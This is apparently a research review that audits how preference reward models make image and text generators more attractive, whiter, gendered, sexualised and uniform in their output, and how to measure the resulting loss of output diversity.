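All these figures depend on a program that estimates attractiveness. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026), Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues tested similar programs against 550 human raters. Scores from programs trained on the same two photo collections that Mannering and colleagues used correlated with people's ratings at only 0.48 and 0.51. Measurement error is unlikely to explain a rise from 0.15 to 0.87, but human raters should check smaller differences.

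### Sexualised images

Abdel Magid and colleagues used ReNO to study bodies. Their prompts described everyday scenes, such as a full-body photograph of a man riding a bike, and never asked for sexual content. A classifier then rated how sexual each image was, and another program measured how much of the visible person, excluding the face, was bare skin.

Optimising for PickScore increased the share of sexualised images by an average of 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male ones. The classifier had four levels, and every image above the lowest counted as sexualised, so these figures include mild cases. Bare skin increased 2.3 times as much for women as for men. The optimisation ran for 100 steps, twice the number in Eyring and colleagues' main experiments.

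PickScore raised both measures more than any other target, including the neutral one, which was not trained on human data. The main paper describes the neutral target as favouring fine detail, but the formula in the supplement by Abdel Magid and colleagues favours images with little of it. Either way, the comparison suggests that disturbing the noise alone doesn't produce the whole effect.

PickScore's training data may be responsible. An earlier study found child sexual abuse material in the dataset, so some of the web app's users were evidently seeking sexual images. Their preferences may also have affected the reward model's scores for ordinary prompts. Checking this would require comparing the chosen and rejected images for non-sexual prompts.

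Developers can also narrow the range of bodies and faces without a reward model. *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025) examined 5,984 generated images and attributed this narrowing partly to negative prompting, in which a developer or user gives the generator a list of things to avoid. Its raters judged images of non-binary people to be younger and more sexualised.

### Changes in skin colour and perceived race

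Abdel Magid and colleagues also tested whether optimisation changes a person's apparent race. They first searched for starting noise that would produce, for example, a Black woman from the prompt "photo of a doctor working in a hospital". Then they optimised the image for one reward model at a time. A CLIP-based classifier compared the images with photographs of people who had stated their own race and gender.

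After images of Black subjects were optimised with HPS or ImageReward, the classifier labelled more than 80% of them as White. Across all non-White subjects, it labelled 89.2% of images as White after optimisation with HPS, 76.1% with ImageReward and 36.2% with CLIP. The vast majority of images that started as White stayed White.

Finding each starting noise took up to 400 optimisation steps, so almost any disturbance might have returned the generator to its usual doctor, who was probably White. A second experiment makes this explanation less likely. When the researchers lowered the reward instead of raising it, non-White subjects largely stayed non-White, and with HPS and ImageReward more of the other subjects became Black. The scores from HPS and ImageReward had the same bias. In sets of pictures that differed mainly in race or gender, both models ranked White people highest and Asian people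 lowest, even when the prompt described a "dishonest" person.

The exact percentages are less certain. The classifier compared whole workplace scenes with plain portraits, so a change in lighting, clothes or background could have affected the label. Synthetic people also have no actual race, so the figures show only how the classifier labelled them.

Mannering and colleagues' noise optimisation can't confirm the result because their classifier labelled all 300 faces as White before optimisation. When they tuned a face generator on PickScore, non-White faces commonly became White.

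White people's share of the output probably rose when Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tuned a video generator on HPSv2.1, although their paper, *From Preferences to Prejudice*, reports that White people became less over-represented. The reported fall seems to contradict these findings, but it is probably an artefact of the paper's measure, which subtracts an equal share from each group's actual share. The figures add up only if the equal share was a quarter before tuning, when four groups appeared, and a half afterwards, when only two did. Adding those shares back gives 89% White people before tuning and 93% after.

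The same calculation gives 87% after tuning on HPSv2.0 and 88% with PickScore. These changes are small, but 89% of the people in the generator's images were already White before tuning, which left little room for an increase. Abdel Magid and colleagues deliberately started with non-White subjects, so they could observe a change that Cai and colleagues' test would mostly have missed.

### Why one audit produced women and the other men

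The two image audits appear to conflict over gender. In Mannering and colleagues' 300 optimised images, 61 faces changed from male to female and only 3 from female to male. Most faces that changed age group became younger. But in Abdel Magid and colleagues' audit, the classifier relabelled 39% of women as men after optimisation with ImageReward, and 26% after optimisation with CLIP.

One difference is the reward model. Mannering and colleagues used HPSv2.1 for those 300 images, and their results with edited faces suggest why CLIP would behave differently. CLIP's scores rose when they made a face more masculine (0.28) and fell when they added lipstick (−0.31). PickScore's scores rose when they added lipstick (0.51), and the face generator tuned on PickScore also produced more feminine faces.

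Cai and colleagues measured the gender preference more directly. They scored pictures of men and women doing the same 42 activities, using prompts that mentioned only a "person". They also tuned the video generator on three of the reward models.

| Reward model | Average score for men minus women (standard deviations) | Men in the tuned generator's videos |
|---|---|---|
| None (before tuning) | – | 90% |
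| HPSv2.0 | 0.60 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% |

Two versions of the same reward model shifted the generator's share of men in opposite directions, so auditors should record the exact version. HPSv2.1 scored women only a tenth of a standard deviation higher than men, yet the share of men fell by 29 percentage points. CLIP was almost neutral in this test (a difference of −0.07), so its higher scores for masculine faces may not extend to pictures of whole scenes.

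A further experiment gives good evidence that the reward causes such shifts. Cai and colleagues trained one reward model on data in which the man always won and another on data in which the woman always won. The two datasets used the same images and differed only in which gender won. Tuning with the first reward model produced 98% men, and tuning with the second produced 65% men.

It is less clear that the ordinary reward models learned their preferences from raters. In HPSv2.0's training data, raters preferred men for 18 of 26 activities. In PickScore's data, they preferred women for 11 of 18, a split that could easily happen by chance.

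The prompts also differed. Mannering and colleagues asked only for a face, while Abdel Magid and colleagues named occupations such as firefighter, pilot and CEO. In the second study, reward models tended to give higher scores to the gender that makes up most of an occupation's workforce, according to US labour statistics. The exceptions all favoured men, who scored higher in some mostly female occupations. A female firefighter in an image could become male because the reward model scores a man as a better match for the prompt.

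The reward models' association between gender and occupation resembles the human preference for typical examples. But the tested models included CLIP, which was not trained on preference data, so the association may come from captioned pictures on the internet. The gender differences were smaller when the pictures showed uniforms and workplaces, perhaps because the person's sex was then less useful for identifying the occupation.

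Classifier error may also contribute. Random mistakes wouldn't produce 61 changes in one direction and 3 in the other, but a classifier could label people as women because of their smooth skin and youthful faces. To settle the matter, an auditor could run both sets of prompts with every reward model, use one classifier throughout, and have people check a sample. Cai and colleagues checked 400 videos by hand, and their automated gender labels agreed well with people's.

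### Attractive faces in finished generators

Alvero and colleagues studied finished generators instead of reward models. Their prompts named an occupation, a sex and an ethnic or national group, such as a Nigerian female doctor, but never mentioned appearance. Human raters scored attractiveness on a scale from 1 to 7. They rated faces from all 23 generators with enough images for a comparison as more attractive than photographs of real people, by 0.34 to 2.06 points.

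Preference tuning probably contributes to the attractiveness of generated people. Playground 2.5, the aesthetically tuned relative of SDXL, scored higher than SDXL on all three automated measures of attractiveness. But Stable Diffusion 1.5, released in 2022, also scored more than a standard deviation above the photographs on each measure. Its developers had used the LAION predictor to filter the training images, which may explain some of the attractiveness. Comparing finished generators can't separate these causes, because the generators differ in training data and design as well as in tuning.

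The gap between groups was also larger in generated images than in photographs. On the two main automated measures, White people scored 0.23 and 0.38 standard deviations higher than Black people in photographs, and 0.61 and 0.74 higher in generated images. These measures may be biased, but a constant bias would affect photographs and generated images equally. Adjusting for skin lightness, apparent age, facial fat and blur hardly changed the gap, so lighter skin alone doesn't explain it.

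Relying on the automated measures alone would also have given the wrong trend for newer generators. From Midjourney version 6 to version 8, the attractiveness gap between its faces and photographs grew from 0.97 to 1.62 points in human ratings but shrank from 0.88 to 0.36 standard deviations on the automated measures.

### Evidence of harm

Mannering and colleagues warn that tuned generators could spread a narrow ideal of beauty and make people less satisfied with their own bodies. Evidence from other idealised images suggests a small average effect. *Have You Taken the A4 Challenge?*, a study of a thinness trend on Chinese social media, summarises two meta-analyses. One, covering more than 200 studies, found a correlation of 0.07 between media exposure and women's body dissatisfaction, but 0.26 among women who were already dissatisfied. In the other, dissatisfaction rose by an average of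 0.03 standard deviations after people saw idealised images, and by 0.34 among people at risk of an eating disorder.

Individual experiments can give a stronger impression. Castellanos Silva and Steins (2023), in *Social media and body dissatisfaction in young adults*, showed 226 people Instagram images for three minutes. Dissatisfaction rose after images of conventional beauty ideals and fell after images of diverse bodies. The study measured an immediate reaction, which may not last. Some experimenters also strengthen the effect on purpose. In *Does Exposure to Thin Ideal Bodies Increase Self-Disgust?*, for example, participants had to compare themselves with each photograph, which people may not do when scrolling through pictures.

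There is less research on AI images, and it mostly concerns altered pictures of oneself. *When the AI Self Becomes the Ideal Self* (Soman, Mishra and Chakladar, 2026) found only eight eligible studies. *Impact of artificial intelligence-generated self-images on children's body image development* surveyed about 300 children in Mexico. Average body satisfaction was 2.1 among those with high exposure to generative AI and 3.0 among those with low exposure. The survey can't show whether the images lowered their satisfaction or whether dissatisfied children used the tools more. None of this research tests whether faces from a preference-tuned generator do more harm than those from its base model.

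Attractive AI faces may also affect how people judge others. Alvero and colleagues asked 570 people to assess job applicants, some of whose profiles had AI-generated faces. Participants who saw the AI faces recommended 72.5% of the real candidates for an interview, while those who saw only ordinary photographs recommended 77.4%. The researchers had chosen AI faces with an average attractiveness rating of 5.75 out of 7, so typical AI faces might have less effect. Retouched photographs had no such effect, but the retouching was slight, so the experiment doesn't establish whether attractiveness or something else about the AI faces was responsible.

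## Testing text reward models for a liking for familiar prose

Familiarity is easier to measure in text than in pictures. A language model can assign a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer, and these probabilities indicate how closely the answer follows common usage. An auditor can use them to check whether raters, and the reward models trained on their choices, favour familiar prose over less familiar prose of the same quality, although it is hard to make sure that the quality is the same.

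### Comparing answers of equal quality

The auditor starts with pairs of answers to the same prompt that have the same correctness rating. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), annotators still consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. They also chose the second answer slightly more often than the first, so the auditor should vary the order.

Next, a base model computes the log probability of each answer. The total falls with every added token, so the auditor divides it by the number of tokens. Very short answers can still seem improbable. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, at first scored stories without their writing prompts. One story, consisting only of the word "Silence", scored 6.2 nats (natural-log units) per token, or an average token probability of 0.2%. They fixed this by putting the prompt before the story, which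 gave the base model context for predicting it.

The last step is a logistic regression of the raters' choices on the differences between the answers:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(αΔ + γL))

Here Δ is A's log probability per token minus B's, and L is the difference in length. A positive α means that raters favour the more predictable answer. If α is 0.6 and A is more predictable by 0.5 nats per token, raters choose A 57% of the time when both answers are the same length. The auditor then fits the same equation to the win probabilities implied by the reward model's scores. If this α is larger than the raters', the scores exaggerate the raters' preference for predictable text.

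Equal ratings don't guarantee equal quality. Nik Khah and Bahreini used a small open model, Zephyr, to try to make pairs of stories that differed only in predictability. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes word choice more random, produced a less predictable story in 19 of 20 pairs. But some of these stories were incoherent. In one, a river was missing from a map that showed it. Pairing ordinary stories that differed in predictability led to similar problems. When they read eight pairs without knowing which story was which, they preferred the more predictable one in six. Eight pairs is very few, and four of them were extreme cases, but a positive α could clearly reflect a reasonable dislike of incoherent writing.

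### A mild preference among raters

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025; not the group that made the image reward model MPS) measured what they call typicality bias in *Verbalized Sampling*, using HelpSteer, a dataset of rated answers. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings and used predictability to explain which answer in each pair was rated more helpful. The estimated weight on predictability, α, was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of about 0.07.

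When two answers differed by one standard deviation of the predictability differences, the more typical one won about 59% of the time, so the preference is about as mild as the one for curved objects. Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting for correctness gave an α of 0.46 to 0.49.

The statistical evidence for a positive α is strong, but what α measures is less certain. Zhang and colleagues treat correctness as the answer's true usefulness, but a clear, complete answer is more helpful than a muddled one that is equally correct. Clear answers may also be more predictable, so α could partly reflect a preference for helpful answers. The regression also had no term for length, so some of the 0.57 could come from a preference for longer answers.

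In a second check across four preference datasets and five base models, the base model gave the preferred answer the higher probability in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, depending on the dataset and model. This is weaker evidence because the researchers didn't match the answers on correctness, and in one dataset GPT-4 made the choices instead of people.

Zhang and colleagues argue that this bias causes mode collapse, in which a tuned generator keeps giving nearly the same answer. They use the typicality calculation described earlier, in which tuning raises the base model's probabilities to the power 1 + α/β. That calculation uses the log probability of the whole answer, but they estimated α per token, so the matching exponent for an answer of T tokens is 1 + α/(Tβ). With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6.7 for a one-token answer but only 1.03 for a 200-token answer.

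The smaller exponent can still matter. If one answer is more predictable than another by 0.1 nats per token, tuning multiplies its odds by about 1.8. That could make long answers noticeably more conventional, but it wouldn't make a generator write the same essay every time. The argument is more convincing for one-word answers and short jokes.

### What the prompting remedy recovered

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, which needs no training. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, rather than for one joke. The idea is that a model giving its most typical reply would answer the request for one joke with a particular joke, but the request for five with a varied list.

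The table shows their results for creative writing. The first figure in each cell is a diversity score out of 100, based on how different the texts are in meaning. The figure in brackets is people's average rating, from 1 to 4, of how different two outputs were.

| Task | One answer per request | Several answers per request | Several answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 (1.90) | 18.3 (2.07) | 21.9 (2.39) |
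| Stories | 22.2 (2.74) | 29.6 (2.76) | 34.7 (3.06) |
| Jokes | 30.0 (1.83) | 58.8 (2.93) | 62.5 (3.01) |

Simply asking for several answers accounts for most of the increase in the diversity score, including nearly nine-tenths of it for jokes. In people's ratings, adding probabilities contributes more for poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), by another group, found that the technique did about as well as just asking for all the answers, or worse. With GPT-4o and up to 100 answers to simple questions, one version of the plain request covered 92.8% of the possible answers, and adding probabilities reduced this to 87.2%.

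Zhang and colleagues also followed one model, Tülu 3 70B, through its training. With ordinary prompts, diversity fell from 22.5 in the base model to 5.3 after direct preference optimisation. Verbalized sampling kept it at about 15, two-thirds of the base model's level. Much of the variety was therefore still available after tuning, although ordinary prompts no longer produced it.

This doesn't show that raters' taste had suppressed the variety, because asking for several different answers should increase variety regardless of what caused the narrowing. The request may also fail with weaker models, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. When Nik Khah and Bahreini asked Zephyr for a story with a probability below 10%, the result was less predictable than an ordinary story in only 11 of 29 pairs. They suspect that the model produced melodrama, which is unusual but still fairly predictable.

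### Frequent words

A preference in the raters' choices may not carry over to the reward model, so the model needs its own test. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested ten open reward models with the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as the answer, about 128,000 tokens for some models and 256,000 for others. The paper then compared the scores with how often each word occurs in English.

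More frequent words scored significantly higher in eight of the ten models. The effect appeared in all ten when the question asked for the "best" thing and in seven when it asked for the "worst". Christian and colleagues compare this to the mere exposure effect.

Positive words are also common in English, which could explain the results for "greatest" and "best". After the researchers controlled for each word's sentiment, the effect remained significant in five models for "greatest", two for "best" and eight for "worst". The bias therefore persists only in part and depends heavily on how the question is worded. There were also exceptions, such as one model whose highest-scoring answers included "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own.

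The bias may come from the base model as well as from raters' taste. A reward model for text usually starts as a language model, which has already learned which words are common. Christian and colleagues suspect that some of this knowledge affects the scores, and they found that reward models built on the same base model tended to rank words similarly. An auditor could test this by training a reward model from the same base model on randomly shuffled preferences. If frequent words still scored higher, the raters' choices couldn't be the cause. However, scores for single words give little indication of how a model would judge a paragraph.

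### Lists, jargon and vague claims

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, ran matched-pair tests on whole answers. They had GPT-4o rewrite answers to be longer, more list-like, heavier on jargon, more flattering or vaguer. A second rewrite removed the added feature, so both versions in a pair were rewrites. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the researchers compared the majority verdict with the choices of four reward models and three language models acting as judges.

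People and reward models agreed most about lists. The models preferred the list version in 89.5% of pairs, people preferred it about as often, and the two disagreed on only 12.6% of pairs. This liking for lists fits the fluency theory, since lists are easy to scan. It seems to be a real human preference that the reward models have learned.

The reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness, and favoured both features far more often than people did. The models also chose the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs. Language models acting as judges preferred the flattering answer about 75–85% of the time. People preferred it about 50% of the time, and the reward models' rate was close to that.

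The reward models' training data show only a slight preference for jargon. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when just one answer contained jargon, raters chose it 54.4% of the time, compared with 65.5% for lists. In ordinary data, technical terms may come with real expertise, so raters can have good reason to choose the answer that contains them. Rewriting adds the terms without the expertise, and a model that has learned to reward the terms themselves will choose wrongly. The rewrites may also have made the jargon more obvious and annoying to people than it normally is.

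Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the reward models on extra pairs in which the answer with the unwanted feature lost. This reduced average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. But disagreement about lists rose to 17.3%, because the training changed a preference that already matched people's.

These results don't fit a simple liking for familiar prose. Jargon uses rare words and makes an answer harder to read, so fluency theory predicts that people will dislike it and that a reward model trained on their choices will score it lower. Vague claims may be more predictable than specific ones, but Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't measure this. An auditor could compute the log probabilities of their rewritten answers and test whether predictability explains the scores better than the five features do.

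### Readers of poems and stories

Preferences about helpful answers may be a poor guide to literary taste. The best-known experiment on that subject is from 2024, when Brian Porter and Edouard Machery compared poems by ChatGPT-3.5 with poems by writers such as Shakespeare, Dickinson and Eliot. According to Smithsonian Magazine, 1,634 people each read five poems by a famous poet and five that ChatGPT had written in that poet's style. They did slightly worse than chance at telling them apart.

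A further 696 people rated poems on characteristics such as beauty, rhythm and originality. Those who didn't know who had written the poems rated the AI ones more favourably, according to a press release from Nature Asia. Participants who were told that a poem was by an AI rated it lower, whoever had written it. This bias against the AI label can't make raters favour one output over another when they know both are from an AI.

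Porter and Machery suggest that the AI poems were easier for non-experts to understand. In a passage quoted by PsyPost, they add that readers may "misinterpret the complexity of human poems as incoherence generated by AI". This is close to the fluency theory, but the experiment didn't vary difficulty separately from authorship. The famous poems also differed from ChatGPT's in age, vocabulary and subject. A stronger test would compare easier and harder versions of the same poem.

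*Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) provides some independent support for the first step of the explanation. Readers found the human text easier to read in only about 30% of pairs, and they tended to assume the easier text was the human one.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2024) disputes the poems' quality in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, a reply that discusses the same experiments. His verdict and the ratings can both be right, because a banal poem may be pleasant on a single reading.

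Later studies found that trained readers have different preferences. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers with postgraduate training in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers compared prose by human writers with prose by prompted AI models. The trained readers strongly preferred the human writing. General readers chose the AI's excerpts for writing quality in 50–62% of comparisons, depending on the model, and hardly agreed with one another (kappa of 0.08, versus 0.41 for the trained readers). Averaging such choices would cancel most individual tastes and leave a slight preference for the AI's prose.

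Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, offer a possible reason for the difference. They modelled the preferences of 101 readers across five collections of stories, using 17 measurable features of the text. Readability and vocabulary best predicted most lay readers' choices, while themes, rhetoric and emotional development mattered more for most experts. However, each collection had only one kind of reader, so differences between the stories could explain some of this contrast. The method also measures how much a feature matters to a reader but not whether the reader likes it.

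In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), experts preferred the human excerpt for writing quality 82.7% of the time when the AI had only received a prompt. After the researchers fine-tuned the AI on a particular author's books, experts preferred the human excerpt about 38% of the time. Lay readers' preference for the human excerpt fell from 44% to about 31%. The study suggests that fine-tuning removed clichés and other mannerisms that experts had used to recognise AI writing. Experts may therefore dislike the usual chatbot style rather than predictable prose in general.

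### Writers that changed and judges that didn't

If preference training passes on a taste for predictable prose, a tuned model should favour such prose when it judges writing by people or other models. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this in September 2026 with two open model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. Each family has a base version, a version after supervised fine-tuning (training to imitate example answers), and a version after direct preference optimisation. OLMo-2 also has a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

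Every version wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. The researchers measured how predictable the stories were under the other family's base model. Every version also judged 200 pairs of the other family's stories, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to each story being better. In the table, the judge's lean is how many percentage points a story's chance of winning rises when the story is 1 nat per token more predictable, with length held equal.

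| Training stage | Surprise of OLMo-2's stories | Lean of OLMo-2 as judge | Surprise of Zephyr's stories | Lean of Zephyr as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.915 nats | 5.7 | 2.105 nats | −2.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9.2% lower | 4.8 | 24.9% lower | −2.3 |
| Preference optimisation | 7.0% lower | 6.4 | 24.0% lower | −7.6 |
| Final reinforcement learning | 7.7% lower | 6.9 | – | – |

Training made both model families' writing more predictable but hardly changed how they judged stories. OLMo-2's preference for predictable stories grew by about 1 percentage point per nat, while Zephyr's estimates fell. The average pair of stories differed in predictability by less than half a nat, and for such a pair no judge's preference for the more predictable story grew by as much as 1 percentage point.

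The intervals are wide because there were only ten prompts. The researchers calculated that the growth could have been as much as 2.7 points for an average pair and about 5 for the pairs that differed most. Even so, no upper limit exceeds 7 points per nat. An α of 0.57, as in the HelpSteer data, corresponds to about 14 points per nat when two answers are otherwise evenly matched. The judges therefore don't seem to have gained a preference as strong as the HelpSteer raters', although the comparison is rough because the tasks and the models used to measure predictability differed.

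It is less certain whether each judge favoured or avoided predictable stories. Most of the more predictable stories came from later training stages, so a judge that appeared to do either might have been responding to something else about them. The study also covered only models with 7 billion parameters.

The wording of the question mattered much more than training. When asked which story was "better", every judge usually preferred an intact story to a scrambled copy of it. When asked which was "more creative", all the trained judges failed this check, and one chose the scrambled copy 87% of the time. An auditor who uses a language model in place of human raters should run the same check first.

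*Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) found that other language models overrate predictable text when they evaluate grammar correction and text written from data. The study examined finished models, so it can't show when the bias arose. In OLMo-2, the base model already favoured predictable stories, and it was the only judge whose preference was statistically distinguishable from zero. Some of a trained judge's bias may therefore come from pre-training, as Christian and colleagues suspect of the word-frequency bias.

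### Whether preference data cause the sameness

The judges' results are strong evidence against one version of the claim, that preference training gives a model a general preference for predictable writing. They are weaker evidence about the preference data, because the judges were generators, not reward models, and their training had not taught them to compare two stories. A generator could learn from its raters' choices to write more conventionally without applying the same standard when judging.

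A more direct problem is that nearly all of the fall in surprise came during supervised fine-tuning, before the models had learned from any choices between answers. Preference optimisation didn't reduce surprise further, but it did make OLMo-2's stories more familiar to its own fully trained model. It may therefore have added a house style without making the writing more predictable to an outside reader.

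Other studies place the loss of variety later in training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and direct preference optimisation reduced it. After tuning, 40–79% of the questions in one test produced answers that all had the same meaning. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning can increase or reduce diversity, depending on the model and the data.

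These findings are compatible because Nik Khah and Bahreini measured how predictable each story was, while the diversity studies measured how much outputs differ from one another. A generator can write ten conventional stories with ten different plots. Supervised fine-tuning could make the prose conventional, and preference optimisation could then reduce the number of plots.

Preference data probably contribute to sameness, but the evidence doesn't support Zhang and colleagues' claim that typicality bias is its fundamental cause. Raters prefer familiar prose only mildly, some of that preference may be for better writing, and another stage of training can make prose more predictable without the raters' preference. Strong optimisation can also reduce variety even when preferences are unbiased.

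A direct test would resemble Cai and colleagues' experiment with reward models trained to favour men or women. Researchers could take one model after supervised fine-tuning and tune two copies of it with the same settings, one on ordinary preference data and the other on data rebalanced so that the more predictable of two equally good answers won half the time. If both copies lost the same amount of variety, the raters' liking for familiar prose would not be the cause of the loss.

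## Measuring how alike the outputs become

Common measures of variety can give conflicting results for the same outputs. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared a language model's stories before and after training in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*. A score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average difference in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. An auditor comparing how much variety two tuned models have lost therefore has to decide what should vary before choosing a measure.

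### Within a prompt, across prompts and across models

Homogenisation, or outputs becoming more alike, can happen at three levels. Within a prompt, ten requests for a portrait of a doctor produce nearly the same portrait each time. Across prompts, the doctor, the farmer and the pianist all have the same face or golden light. Across models, people who use competing services get the same picture or joke.

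Sameness within a prompt, across prompts and across models can each change without the others. If a generator always draws the same doctor and the same farmer, but the two look quite different, its images vary across prompts but not within them. Someone choosing among four candidate images will mainly notice the lack of variety within a prompt. Sameness across prompts and models matters more for how a magazine or website looks after a year of using such images.

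### Average distance and the Vendi score

Most measures of variety start from embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a network computes for a picture or text, and similar items get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 if they point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated. The average pairwise distance is 1 minus the average similarity over all pairs of outputs.

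Generators with the same average distance can produce very different sets of images. Suppose a generator makes four portraits, three of them identical and the fourth completely unlike them. Three of the six pairs have a distance of 0 and three have a distance of 1, so the average is 0.5. A second generator makes four different portraits, and every pair has a distance of 0.5. Its average is also 0.5, though most people would call its portraits more varied.

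The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022) proposed in *The Vendi Score*, does separate these cases. It puts the similarities between n outputs into an n × n matrix, divides the matrix by n and finds its eigenvalues λ_i, which add up to 1. The score is

exp(−Σ λ_i log λ_i)

This score is an effective number of different outputs. It equals 1 if all the outputs are identical and n if no two have anything in common. When the outputs form groups of identical items with nothing in common between groups, the nonzero eigenvalues are each group's share of the outputs. The first generator's nonzero eigenvalues are therefore 0.75 and 0.25, which give a score of 1.75. The second generator's are 0.625, 0.125, 0.125 and 0.125, which give a score of 2.93.

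Average distance also becomes less sensitive as variety increases. In a large sample of equally common, unrelated kinds of picture, going from ten kinds to twenty raises the average distance only from 0.90 to 0.95, while the Vendi score doubles from 10 to 20.

Neither measure reflects quality, so a generator producing random garbage could score well. Friedman and Dieng say the Vendi score needs a quality measure alongside it. The score also can't exceed the number of outputs, so an auditor should compare equal numbers from each generator.

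Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 measures on sets of Wikipedia sentences. They varied the number of topics, how evenly the sentences covered them, and how closely related the topics were. The Vendi score's ranking of the sets correlated with the true order at 0.77 on average, and Graph Entropy reached 0.88. Average pairwise distance did worse, and the researchers advise against using it. However, it did better with a different embedding model, and each set had 10,000 sentences, far more than people usually generate for one prompt.

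More variety in the embeddings doesn't necessarily mean more ideas. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 language models for metaphors about 12 topics. Telling the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery raised the effective number of dimensions in the embeddings from 44 to 120. But when another language model sorted the answers by their central idea, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that was not statistically significant. The count is uncertain because the share of answers the sorting model couldn't classify roughly doubled. Still, an auditor should check whether a sample repeats something readers would recognise, such as a metaphor, plot or pose.

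### Asking for variety

Another approach is to request different things and see whether the generator produces them. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces DivGenBench, a set of 3,200 prompts that each specify a particular quality. The prompts are split equally among faces, art styles, layout and tone. One is for a Rococo painting of a fire hydrant, and another is for three boats on a white background.

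Each group of prompts has its own score:

- Face similarity is the average similarity between face-recognition embeddings. A lower value means more varied faces.
- Style coverage starts by finding the painting in the WikiArt collection that most resembles each generated image. It estimates how much of the collection would turn up if the generator made unlimited images, then divides by the same estimate for real paintings. A score of 0.179 means about 18% of the range of real paintings.
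- Layout dispersion measures how much the positions of objects differ between images from the same prompt.
- Photographic variance adds the standard deviations of the images' saturation, brightness and contrast.

These scores don't measure whether each picture has the quality requested in its prompt. A generator that painted Cubist pictures when asked for Rococo ones, and Rococo when asked for Cubist, would get the same style coverage score as one that followed its prompts. Good coverage is also weak evidence of what a generator does when a prompt leaves the style open, since it may be able to paint in 27 styles and still produce glossy photographs by default.

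### Plotting reward against diversity

To see how variety changes during tuning, the auditor saves a copy of the generator before training and at regular intervals during it. Each copy produces images or texts from the same prompts, with the same settings and, for images, the same starting noise. The auditor records the reward, a diversity measure for each level being studied, and some quality scores that were not used in training.

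The most useful graph plots diversity against reward, which lets the auditor compare two methods at the same reward. Plotting against training steps is less useful because one method may change a generator more in 20 steps than another does in 300. If the reward keeps rising while independent quality scores fall, the generator is probably over-optimising the reward. A fall in diversity alone is weaker evidence of over-optimisation, because optimising for a narrow preference makes outputs more alike even when the reward model is accurate.

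With image generators, an auditor can also find out which steps make the images alike. Barceló and colleagues started each image with the tuned generator and switched to the base model partway through. The early, noisiest steps affected the result most, probably because they determine broad features such as the structure of a face. If images remain alike after an early switch, tuning has changed the early steps.

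### What happened to FLUX

Chen and colleagues tuned FLUX Dev with three existing methods. DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO generate several images for a prompt and make the ones that score above the group's average more likely. SRPO uses the reward model's gradients. The first two ran for 300 steps and SRPO ran for 20. They tuned FLUX once with HPSv2.1 as the reward and once with HPSv2.1 plus CLIP's score for how well the image matches the prompt.

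| Method | Reward | HPSv2.1 | GenEval accuracy | Face similarity | Style coverage | Layout dispersion | Photographic variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX before tuning | – | 0.310 | 0.663 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | HPSv2.1 | 0.361 | 0.522 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | HPSv2.1 | 0.367 | 0.517 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| SRPO | HPSv2.1 | 0.296 | 0.623 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
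| DanceGRPO | HPSv2.1 + CLIP | 0.333 | 0.581 | 0.252 | 0.108 | 0.523 | 0.344 |
| Flow-GRPO | HPSv2.1 + CLIP | 0.343 | 0.636 | 0.276 | 0.133 | 0.506 | 0.316 |
| SRPO | HPSv2.1 + CLIP | 0.310 | 0.659 | 0.306 | 0.198 | 0.559 | 0.402 |

With HPSv2.1 as the only reward, Flow-GRPO raised the target score the most and lost the most variety. Style coverage fell by three-quarters and photographic variance by 59%. GenEval accuracy, which measures whether images include what the prompt asked for, fell from 0.663 to 0.517.

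DanceGRPO reached nearly the same HPSv2.1 score as Flow-GRPO with three times the style coverage. Style coverage may fall faster as the score approaches its limit, or Flow-GRPO may narrow the output more at any score. Telling which would require the full curve for each run, and the table gives only the start and end.

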